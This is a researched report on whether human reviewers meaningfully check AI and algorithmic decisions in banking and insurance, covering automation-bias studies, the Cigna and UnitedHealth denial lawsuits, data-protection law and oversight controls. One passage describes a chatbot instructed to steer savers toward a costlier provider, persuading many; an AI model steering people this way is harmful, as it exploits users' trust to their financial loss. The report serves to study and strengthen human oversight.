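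Reviewers probably pay less attention when errors are rare. If a tool has been right 200 times in a row, checking its next answer feels unnecessary, and usually is. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened applicants less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew, and those who saw more errors used it less.

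Encountering errors may also teach people to check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had repeatedly come across invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. These ratings are self-reported, and careful students may simply notice more invented citations. None of these studies tested error rates of 1% or below, which firms would hope to achieve.

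Some reviewers see only the AI's own account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people supervising an agent that operates a computer. When participants saw a list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

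A manager who approves a suitability letter drafted from an AI's meeting notes is in a similar position. If the notes omit the client's remark about a debt, the letter will still match the notes, so comparing the two will not reveal the omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) concludes that in legal drafting, too, the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. The debt assistant partly avoided this problem by linking each recommendation to the original documents. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers, while evidence they could verify reduced it.

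The effect of time pressure is less clear. Los Angeles court attorneys spend about four minutes on a file, while the assistants who checked past cases for Worledge and colleagues took 14. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the team examined, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Those attorneys had no AI, so this is evidence about hurried review in general. Green says in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) that people who oversee algorithms often work to tight schedules too. But *Stuck on Suggestions* finds that research on whether time pressure increases automation bias is inconclusive, and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

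The effort of disagreeing may matter as much as time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An underwriter who can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse faces that extra work with every refusal.

Reviewers can also have reasons to agree with the AI. The 13 participants the Joint Research Centre interviewed afterwards saw their job as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. In car lending, the gap between people and the algorithm was wider at the thresholds where an underwriter's interests were most likely to diverge from the lender's. The German bankers, who earned money only for being right, disagreed with the AI freely.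 In *It's still not magic*, a report for the London Foundation for Banking & Finance, Patel (2026) argues that human intervention works only if people have the time, expertise, authority and confidence to challenge the system. The bankers had all of these to some degree and still did not beat the AI, so these conditions are probably necessary but not sufficient.

### The arithmetic of review

An example with invented figures shows how these effects combine. Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 recommendations and 3% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 300 errors stops 180 and lets 120 through. The bank then buys a model that is wrong only 1% of the time. Errors are now so rare that the reviewer's attention slips, and the catch rate falls to 30%. The reviewer stops 30 of the 100 errors and lets 70 through.

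Customers are better off, but by less than the bank might expect, because the model's errors fell by two-thirds while the errors that reached customers fell by only about two-fifths. If the new model had been wrong 2% of the time and reviewers' attention had slipped just as much, 140 errors would have reached customers, more than with the old model.

Reviewers also reject sound recommendations. If they rejected 5% of the original model's 9,700 sound recommendations, they would raise 485 false alarms while catching 180 real errors.

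| Invented example, per 10,000 recommendations | 3% wrong, reviewer catches 60% | 2% wrong, reviewer catches 30% | 1% wrong, reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 60 | 30 |
| Errors that get through | 120 | 140 | 70 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 485 | 490 | 495 |

Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, review is worthwhile with the original model if an error that gets through costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a false alarm (485 ÷ 180). With the model that is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold is 16.5 times. The general formula for the threshold is f(1 − e) ÷ (e × c), where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of sound recommendations the reviewer rejects. An error in an irreversible pension transfer would easily exceed either threshold.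 An error in a small fee refund probably wouldn't, particularly if a false alarm means that a customer who is owed money doesn't get it.

The same thing happened with real reviewers in the debt experiment. The creditor had to prove who had owned the debt since the original lender wrote it off, and only six of the 204 reviews compared had a defect on this requirement. Students with the assistant caught half of them, and only 21% of their rejections were correct. On the date of the last payment, where 32 reviews had a defect, 57% of their rejections were correct. On both requirements, students without the assistant raised proportionately more false alarms.

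A single catch rate doesn't show which kinds of error get through. A reviewer who catches 60% of 300 errors may catch nearly every wrong sum and hardly any omissions, so most of the remaining 120 would be omissions.

### Customers who check advice for themselves

The clearest figures on customers come from an online experiment reported by the University of Bayreuth (2026). Participants setting up a savings plan chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index but charged different fees. Without advice, about 64% picked the better provider. When a neutral-looking chatbot recommended it, about 87% did. When the researchers instructed the same AI to recommend the worse provider, only about 34% picked the better one. Telling some participants that their chatbot was a "bank AI" and that the bank could profit from their choice did not measurably reduce its influence. The AI was also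 more persuasive than human advisers.

On those figures, a chatbot that recommended the better fund more than about 57% of the time would leave people better off on average than no advice. That is a low bar, which supports the case for using chatbots to fill the advice gap. But customers are a weak check on a chatbot that is wrong, since roughly half of those who would have chosen correctly alone were talked out of it. The bad advice here was deliberate, and an honest mistake might be more or less persuasive.

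*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with more encouraging results. It offered households a chatbot that helped them decide whether to appeal against their property tax assessment. About 78% of those offered the chatbot started a conversation, and access to it raised the share who appealed without hiring an agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. The conversations suggest that the chatbot helped people weigh the information and act on it. The increase was smaller among less advantaged households, who also have less access to paid help.

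Automation bias carries over to customers most directly, as the Bayreuth figures show. The trouble with summaries is probably worse for them, because they often see only the chatbot's answer, much like the marketing professionals who missed flaws in plain-language explanations. Time pressure and the wish to please an employer matter less. But customers are unlikely to learn from bad experiences as the law students may have done, since someone who asks a chatbot five money questions a year may never find out which answer was wrong.

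The gains in the debt experiment are the hardest to transfer to customers. The students had legal training, a checklist of what to verify and easy access to the original papers, and a customer with a chatbot usually has none of these. Private knowledge made the trade lenders useful, and customers have private knowledge about their own lives, but it helps only if they realise which part of it matters to the decision.

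A professional reviewer can also make customers less careful. Yang and colleagues gave the advice to real customers of the savings bank, who had money to invest in the loans. Customers moved further towards the advice when they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for the riskier loans. A follow-up experiment traced this mainly to emotional trust and found no sign that people followed the advice because they thought it was more accurate. The customers gained by following the advice, because seven of the ten recommendations were right from either source. With worse advice, the banker's involvement would have increased their losses by making the advice more convincing without improving it.

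## What happens when human approval is only a formality?

The reviewers in most of those experiments were at least trying to find mistakes. Patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest American health insurers, allege that the people with final say over their claims hardly looked at them. Both insurers told customers that medical professionals would decide their claims, but the patients allege that software did.

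Cigna's system compares billing codes, and UnitedHealth's predicts how many days of care a patient will need. Neither is generative AI, but both companies say a qualified person approves each denial, which is the safeguard that banks and insurers now promise for generative AI.

### Cigna's PxDx

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, described Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system in March 2023 after examining internal records with The Capitol Forum. The system lists the diagnoses that Cigna accepts as a reason for certain tests and treatments. When the codes on a bill match, Cigna pays automatically. When they don't, the claim goes for signature to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

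According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work for the whole group. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. At five minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

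Alan Muney, whose team designed PxDx, told ProPublica that rejecting a claim after review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills unread. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, having until then paid every claim for the test without review. It estimated that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A proper review would have cost more than it saved. PxDx made such claims cheap to refuse, but a doctor still had to sign the refusals because many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

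Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld it because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and overruled Cigna. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

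Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors. It said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked this way. It also said nobody went without care because the checks took place after treatment. A clinic could correct a code and resubmit the bill, and clinics in Cigna's network were not supposed to pass the cost to the patient. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna also said that a physician individually reviewed claims without a match, no more than 50 at a time.

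Most of this reply concerns how much harm the system did, and it is fairly persuasive on that point, but it doesn't settle whether the doctors made a decision. The 94% are claims that no doctor had to see, so the dispute is about the other 6%. For those, a limit of 50 claims per batch fits the former doctor's description. Cigna went further in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case, saying that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no figure of its own.

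Cigna could also argue that a doctor has little to add to a matching exercise. It accepts more than 200 diagnoses as grounds for a vitamin D test and denies the claim if the bill shows none of them. This is a reasonable defence of the rule but a weaker defence of the doctor's signature, because the doctor is there for patients like van Terheyden, whose reason for the test was in the file but not in the code on the bill.

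Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because doctors used the system. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the federal court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading as contrary to the clear wording of the plan. He held that an algorithm's decision doesn't become the medical director's just because the director "pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

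The same ruling suggests that patients who prove approval was a formality may recover little. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatment. He let them pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans as written, but the only remedy he confirmed was an order to change the process. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue even that, because they had no evidence to counter Cigna's statement that PxDx never handled their insurance claims.

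In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides in the case reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask to sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns older people who need nursing care after leaving hospital. They are covered by Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how long the care should last.

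The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. This account comes from HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), by Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry. Potter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of their predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

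Social media posts about the case often mention a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, patients appealed about two of every 1,000 denials, and nobody tested the other 998. Patients with strong cases, or with a relative able to fight for them, are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the appealed denials more likely to be wrong than the rest. The error rate of nH Predict could therefore be far lower than 90%, although many wrong denials may have gone unchallenged because people in nursing homes are badly placed to appeal.

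Potter also cites broader figures, based on many more appeals. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval, across all insurers and kinds of care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about one denial in ten. For nursing stays, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed denials ended in approval, and 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. Because the difference is small, these figures are better evidence that insurers in general refuse nursing care too readily than that nH Predict is worse than other methods.

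The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) also cites a US Senate investigation from October 2024. The investigation reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted both together, it is unclear how much of the increase the program caused.

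UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls the program a tool for planning care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. When a coordinator can't tell whether a patient qualifies, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. These doctors train for eight to twelve weeks.

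In principle, this is a better design than the one Cigna's former doctors described, because only a doctor with the patient's information can refuse. Whether it works that way depends on how many cases each of the 122 doctors handles and how often they depart from the predicted date. If Potter's account is right, the 1% target would also matter, because a coordinator who could in theory approve a longer stay would have had a personal reason not to.

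Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law overrides several of the patients' state-law claims. He let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The March order requires the company to produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, on the pay and discipline of the staff who make recommendations, and on the work of its internal AI review board. It doesn't have to produce the program's source code or data. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all.

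According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), one measure of the patients' loss is the extra premium they paid for a review by professionals that they didn't get. On that measure, they might not have to show that each denial was wrong, because the human decision would be part of what they bought. UnitedHealth wants to invoke a rule that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator, but the patients say it raised the point too late. As of August 2026, the court had not decided whether the case can proceed as a class action.

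### What these cases suggest about generative AI

Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, has stressed that naviHealth is not generative AI, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Cigna says that PxDx involves no algorithms or AI of any kind. These disputes therefore can't show how often a language model would get a claim wrong, but they do show that a signature can become a formality when an employer has hundreds of thousands of files and the law or a contract requires a professional's name on each refusal.

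The closest well-documented equivalent with generative AI is the court filings, many signed by lawyers, that contained invented citations. An insurer that uses a language model to draft claim decisions faces the same pressure as Cigna did, because much of the saving comes from each reviewer handling more files.

A language model could also make it harder to detect that human approval is only a formality. Van Terheyden grew suspicious because his denial letter was vague. A model that had read his file could have written a letter that mentioned his symptoms and cited the policy, and he might have concluded that a doctor had thought about his case. The model's decision might be better than that of PxDx, which matched codes without looking at the file, but the reviewer could contribute just as little.

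### How the law tests whether a person decided

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, which can include loan refusals. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, a specific law permits it or the person has explicitly consented, and the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. A firm might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve each decision at the end. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, this takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the employee has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data.

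In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice decided a harder case, C-634/21, in which the automated step and the human one took place in different companies. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, had scored an applicant, and a lender then turned the applicant down. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and said the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

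The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that doesn't know how the score works. The agency knows, but it could say it had decided nothing. By treating the score as the decision, the Court put the duties on the company that can explain it. It set no percentage for "strongly", so national courts have to look at what lenders do with the scores. A bank whose underwriters accept nearly every AI draft is in a different position, because everything happens inside one firm, but after this judgment it has little reason to think a nominal approver will be enough.

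In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to individual reviewers. Uber had told the court that employees, not software alone, decided to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that the employees' part was little more than symbolic.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

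The Act also relaxed the old restrictions, so a British bank may now automate most significant decisions unless they rely on especially sensitive data such as health records. The bank must tell customers about the decision, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result if they ask. None of these safeguards applies if a person was meaningfully involved. A bank therefore has an incentive to describe a token review as meaningful, and a customer who wants the safeguards may first have to show that the reviewer did very little.

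The United States has no general federal equivalent, but several states have passed laws on health insurance. California already allowed only a physician or another competent health professional to deny care on medical grounds, and the Cigna plaintiffs rely on that law. Since January 2025 it has also barred AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on those grounds, and it requires the clinician to consider the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of a decision to refuse care. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, most directly addresses the problem at Cigna. It requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

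None of these three laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. That is a weakness, because PxDx was developed under laws that already called for a doctor. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that his team thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that the company's lawyers approved it. The state laws also generally don't bind Medicare Advantage insurers or employers that fund their own health plans, which come under federal law, and they don't apply to loans or to car and home insurance.

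Where no such law applies, an American customer may have only the insurer's promise to rely on, as in the UnitedHealth case. An insurer could then weaken future legal claims by removing the promise of a human decision from its documents.

### What separates a real decision from a formal one

The time a reviewer spends is the easiest thing to check, because the software records it, but it means little unless we know how long a careful check takes. In the Los Angeles debt cases, careful checkers spent more than three times as long on a file as the court's own attorneys. A reviewer might confirm a code match in seconds, but one who must judge whether a patient needed a test can't read even the patient's name and diagnosis in 1.2 seconds, let alone the file.

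A reviewer also needs information that the software didn't use or might have misread. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent to them for denial lacked even the patient's race and gender. With only the code and the policy, they could confirm that the two didn't match, but not whether the patient was an exception. An underwriter who sees only an AI's summary of an application is in much the same position.

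Reviewers need the authority to refuse in practice as well as in their job descriptions. Cigna's medical directors could presumably have declined to sign, and the company says they had no incentive to deny claims. But it also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared, and a doctor who opened every file would have looked very slow. The alleged 1% target would have had a stronger effect on naviHealth's coordinators, because it tied their prospects to agreeing with the prediction.

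A record of refusals shows whether reviewers ever use their authority to reject the AI's recommendations. In the invented bank example, the reviewer would have turned down 665 of the original model's 10,000 recommendations, counting both real errors and false alarms. If the bank's log showed only five refusals, either the model would have to be almost perfect or the reviewers would be approving without checking. Frequent refusals are weaker evidence of how well reviewers check, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often overruled the AI, partly to suit their own preferences. The log therefore needs to include the reason for each refusal, and it is most useful alongside the results of later appeals. If reviewers almost never reject a proposed denial but most appeals succeed, the firm should find out what the appeal panels saw that its reviewers didn't.

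## What makes human control work?

Before a firm can expect real decisions from its reviewers, it has to choose when they see the AI's work. According to Mills, a person can approve an action before it happens, supervise a process while it runs, or review exceptions, the cases that a rule has picked out. Firms can also review a random sample afterwards. For example, an adviser who signs a suitability letter is approving, an employee who watches a bank's chatbot and takes over when a customer becomes distressed is supervising, and a claims manager who reads 50 of last week's 5,000 automatic payments is reviewing a sample.

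### Risk and reversibility

Mills would base the choice on how much a mistake could cost and how easily the firm could undo it. The table applies that idea to four invented cases.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Review a sample afterwards (refunding a card fee) | Set a cap and supervise (a small payment to someone the customer has never paid before) |
| Large loss | Supervise while it runs (moving £40,000 between the customer's own savings accounts) | Approve first (a pension transfer) |

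An action is only reversible in practice if someone notices the mistake in time. An insurer can reverse a refused claim by paying later, but the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases suggest that few patients appeal. Refusals therefore need approval beforehand more than such a table would indicate. Similarly, a bank can correct a chatbot's wrong statement about a mortgage charge in a minute, but the correction comes too late if the customer has already repaid the mortgage because of the error.

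Small losses also add up when software repeats the same mistake for thousands of customers. Random samples are good at finding such mistakes. If 1% of outputs contain a mistake, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one, whether the firm produces 10,000 outputs or a million. But if reviewers recognise only 30% of mistakes when they see them, they need a sample of about 1,000 for the same chance of catching one.

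Reviewing exceptions depends on a good rule for picking them. A firm could ask the model to flag answers it is unsure of, but Saturn found that chatbots rarely signalled doubt when they were wrong. Triggers that don't rely on the model's judgement are safer, such as the size of a payment, a new payee or a blank field in the file. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, similarly recommends in its final guidance of October 2026 that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

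### What helps a reviewer

Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too many cases, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. Several measures address these problems, but researchers have tested only some of them.

The best-supported control is showing the source documents beside the answer, so that a reviewer can confirm what it says. The assistant in the Los Angeles debt trial did this, and the students caught most of its mistakes. But the comparison group had no assistant, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the source passages. The assistant also answered the same seven questions about every file, which probably helped as much, because only a fixed list of questions will reveal what an answer leaves out.

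Reviewers can also record their own view before they see the AI's. Someone who has written "stay in the old plan" has to explain a change of mind, at least to themselves. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the design made them think first, for example by deciding before they saw the AI's answer. People also liked those designs least. The German bankers who judged loans before seeing the AI's estimate disagreed with it freely, but were no more accurate. Deciding first seems to make people more independent, which helps only if they know something useful. It also takes time, because the reviewer has to read the file without the AI's help.

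A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. It adds letters with known mistakes to the queue, counts how many the reviewers stop, and withdraws the rest before they reach a client. Airports test X-ray operators in the same way, by adding images of weapons to pictures of ordinary bags. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably about 50% to 70%. The firm should measure omissions and wrong sums separately, with about 100 of each, because reviewers are likely to catch them at very different rates. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare, although nobody appears to have tested this on advisers or underwriters.

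FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the June draft of its guidance, recommends a cheaper check than planting errors, in which firms investigate when people approve every one of an agent's recommendations unchanged, or overrule it so often that something must be wrong with the agent. Unlike planted errors, though, approval logs can't show how many mistakes got past a reviewer who sometimes rejects recommendations.

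Limiting the number of cases a reviewer handles per hour is reasonable, though little evidence supports it. Research on time pressure and automation bias is inconclusive, and a reviewer with 14 minutes per file can still spend only two of them reading. But a careful check takes some minimum time, and a limit at least stops a firm from setting targets that leave too little time for one. The firm should time careful reviewers on real files before setting the limit, because a round number chosen in advance may be far too low or too high. Such a limit is also incompatible with a scorecard like Cigna's.

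### What works when the reviewer doesn't notice

Other measures protect the customer even if nobody is watching. In its June draft, the FSB suggests requiring one or two people to approve agents' transactions above a certain value, and denying agents direct access to payment systems. A firm can also cap an agent's spending. If an agent can spend at most £500 a day from a customer's account, its mistakes can't cost that customer more than that each day. The same mistake across 10,000 customers could still cost £5 million a day, so the firm also needs a cap on the total.

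A cooling-off period delays the movement of money after a decision. It helps when somebody learns something new during the delay, such as a client who receives a message stating the fee in pounds. Otherwise, the client will probably make the same decision a week later, and can lose money if prices move in the meantime. Caps and delays are common-sense measures, but none of the experiments on human review described earlier tested them.

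A firm may also want a kill switch, which stops the system altogether. Members of a Bank of England advisory group pointed out that turning off a faulty system could also stop payments that people depend on (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Any firm that installs a kill switch therefore needs another way to carry on the work.

Ordinary software that follows fixed rules can check figures and fees automatically. It recalculates every sum, compares each quoted fee with the product's official price list and stops if a required figure is missing. A program that contained the official tax table would avoid many of the mistakes in *TaxCalcBench*. Such checks are a more promising use of software than the text filters that Gehrmann and colleagues tested, because a fee is either on the price list or it isn't. But the program only finds omissions that somebody anticipated. It will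 flag a missing exit fee if a designer made that fee a required figure, but it won't detect that the client is about to move abroad.

### One missing fee, two processes

An invented pension transfer shows how these measures work together. A 50-year-old client has £120,000 in an old plan that charges 1% a year. Moving to a new plan that charges 0.6% would save her about £480 a year, but the old plan charges a 5% exit fee, or £6,000. She expects to retire at 60, so ignoring investment growth, she would save only £4,800 and should stay where she is. The exit fee appears only in a table near the end of the old plan's 60-page document, and the AI leaves it out.

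In the weak process, the AI summarises the document and drafts a letter recommending the transfer. The adviser sees the summary and the letter, which agree because both omit the fee. He has 30 letters to clear that afternoon. Approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, so he approves. The client finds the letter convincing, partly because a professional has signed it. The money moves the next day, and she learns about the fee when her new account opens with £114,000 in it.

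In the strong process, the software blocks the AI from drafting anything until someone has entered the exit fee and the page it came from, and it doesn't treat a blank as zero. An employee gets the fee from the old plan's provider and enters £6,000, and the program calculates that the transfer would take 12.5 years to pay for itself. The adviser has already noted that the move looks sensible because of the lower charges, but he changes his mind when he sees the calculation next to the page showing the fee. If he had approved the transfer anyway, the firm's rule for sums above £50,000 would have sent it to a second adviser. The client would then have received a message saying "leaving your old plan will cost you £6,000" and had a week to respond.

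The strong process can still fail. Some plans might describe the charge as a reduction in the transfer value instead of a fee, and the employee could then enter zero in good faith. Suppose 100 letters would otherwise omit an exit charge. If the software stops 90 and the adviser catches half of the remaining ten, five get through, compared with 50 if the adviser worked alone at the same catch rate. But measures that fail for the same reason protect less than their separate catch rates suggest. In practice more than five would probably get through, because the charges with unusual names are also the ones an adviser is most likely to miss.

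### What supervisors ask in Britain

Britain has no special rules for AI in finance, so the FCA applies its existing ones. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each main area of a firm's business has a named person who is responsible for it and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches there. If an AI adviser misleads customers, the FCA can ask what that person did to prevent it. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Operational resilience rules require firms to keep important services running through disruption.

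Mills assessed how effective each set of rules would be at the five levels of autonomy, from Level 1, where AI is a tool, to Level 5, where AI acts while a human monitors it.

| Rules | Level 1: operator | Level 2: collaborator | Level 3: consultant | Level 4: approver | Level 5: observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point |
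| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure point | Possible failure across the system |
| Regulatory perimeter | Works | More complex | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | Possible mismatch |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point | Possible avoidance of the rules |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point |

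Operational resilience comes under strain first because many firms depend on the same few AI developers even for simple uses. The regulatory perimeter is next, since a general-purpose chatbot can influence what people buy without any authorisation. The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty hold up longest. Mills thinks it will remain clear who is accountable even at Level 5, but that senior managers will find it hard to show they had meaningful control over a system that acts continuously and changes over time. The Consumer Duty has a similar problem with consent at that level, because a customer who agreed once, in general terms, may not understand the thousands of small decisions that follow.

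These ratings are Mills's judgement, informed by what firms and other respondents told him, and the one for Level 3 looks generous. He says the Senior Managers Regime works at Level 3 but may need people to challenge the AI effectively, which reviewers in the experiments often failed to do. Cigna's doctors were Level 4 approvers, and the dispute over whether they decided anything concerns a system much simpler than a language model. A manager could have trouble proving meaningful control long before Level 5.

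Mills recommends that the FCA track how quickly firms move up the levels and explain what "reasonable steps" means as they do. He wants firms to keep testing after launch and to have controls that detect when a system goes outside its limits. He also notes that models that can better show how they reached an answer, and better tools for checking them, could ease the strain. TheCityUK, a trade body, told the review that its members wanted to know how the Senior Managers Regime applies to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved.

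The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need. On 19 October the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. They cover both tools that support staff decisions and customer-facing tools, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

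The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms started using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and their staff had no clear way to report problems or challenge a decision. Others had no formal process for testing and approving new uses. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes better practice at two firms. One kept a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable, which its chatbot used to pass people to human advisers. The other set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before launch. The FCA expects firms to report significant AI near-misses as well as failures, so a firm will need to know what its reviewers catch.

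Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the FCA's position as being that firms can't shift responsibility to an algorithm or a supplier. The findings create no new duties, but Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the FCA will ask for more as AI gains autonomy. The article advises firms to be ready to name who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. He has a point about human review, because an instruction to make oversight meaningful doesn't help a manager work out how many letters an adviser can properly check in an hour.

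### What supervisors ask elsewhere

American brokers answer to FINRA, the industry's own regulator, which works under government supervision. In June 2024 it reminded them that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker that uses a language model to help supervise its staff should have procedures that cover the model's accuracy and reliability. FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists AI agents acting without human validation and approval among the risks, and suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop. State regulators supervise many American banks and non-bank lenders. By late September 2026 their national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, had released an AI framework for the examiners who inspect these firms, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr.

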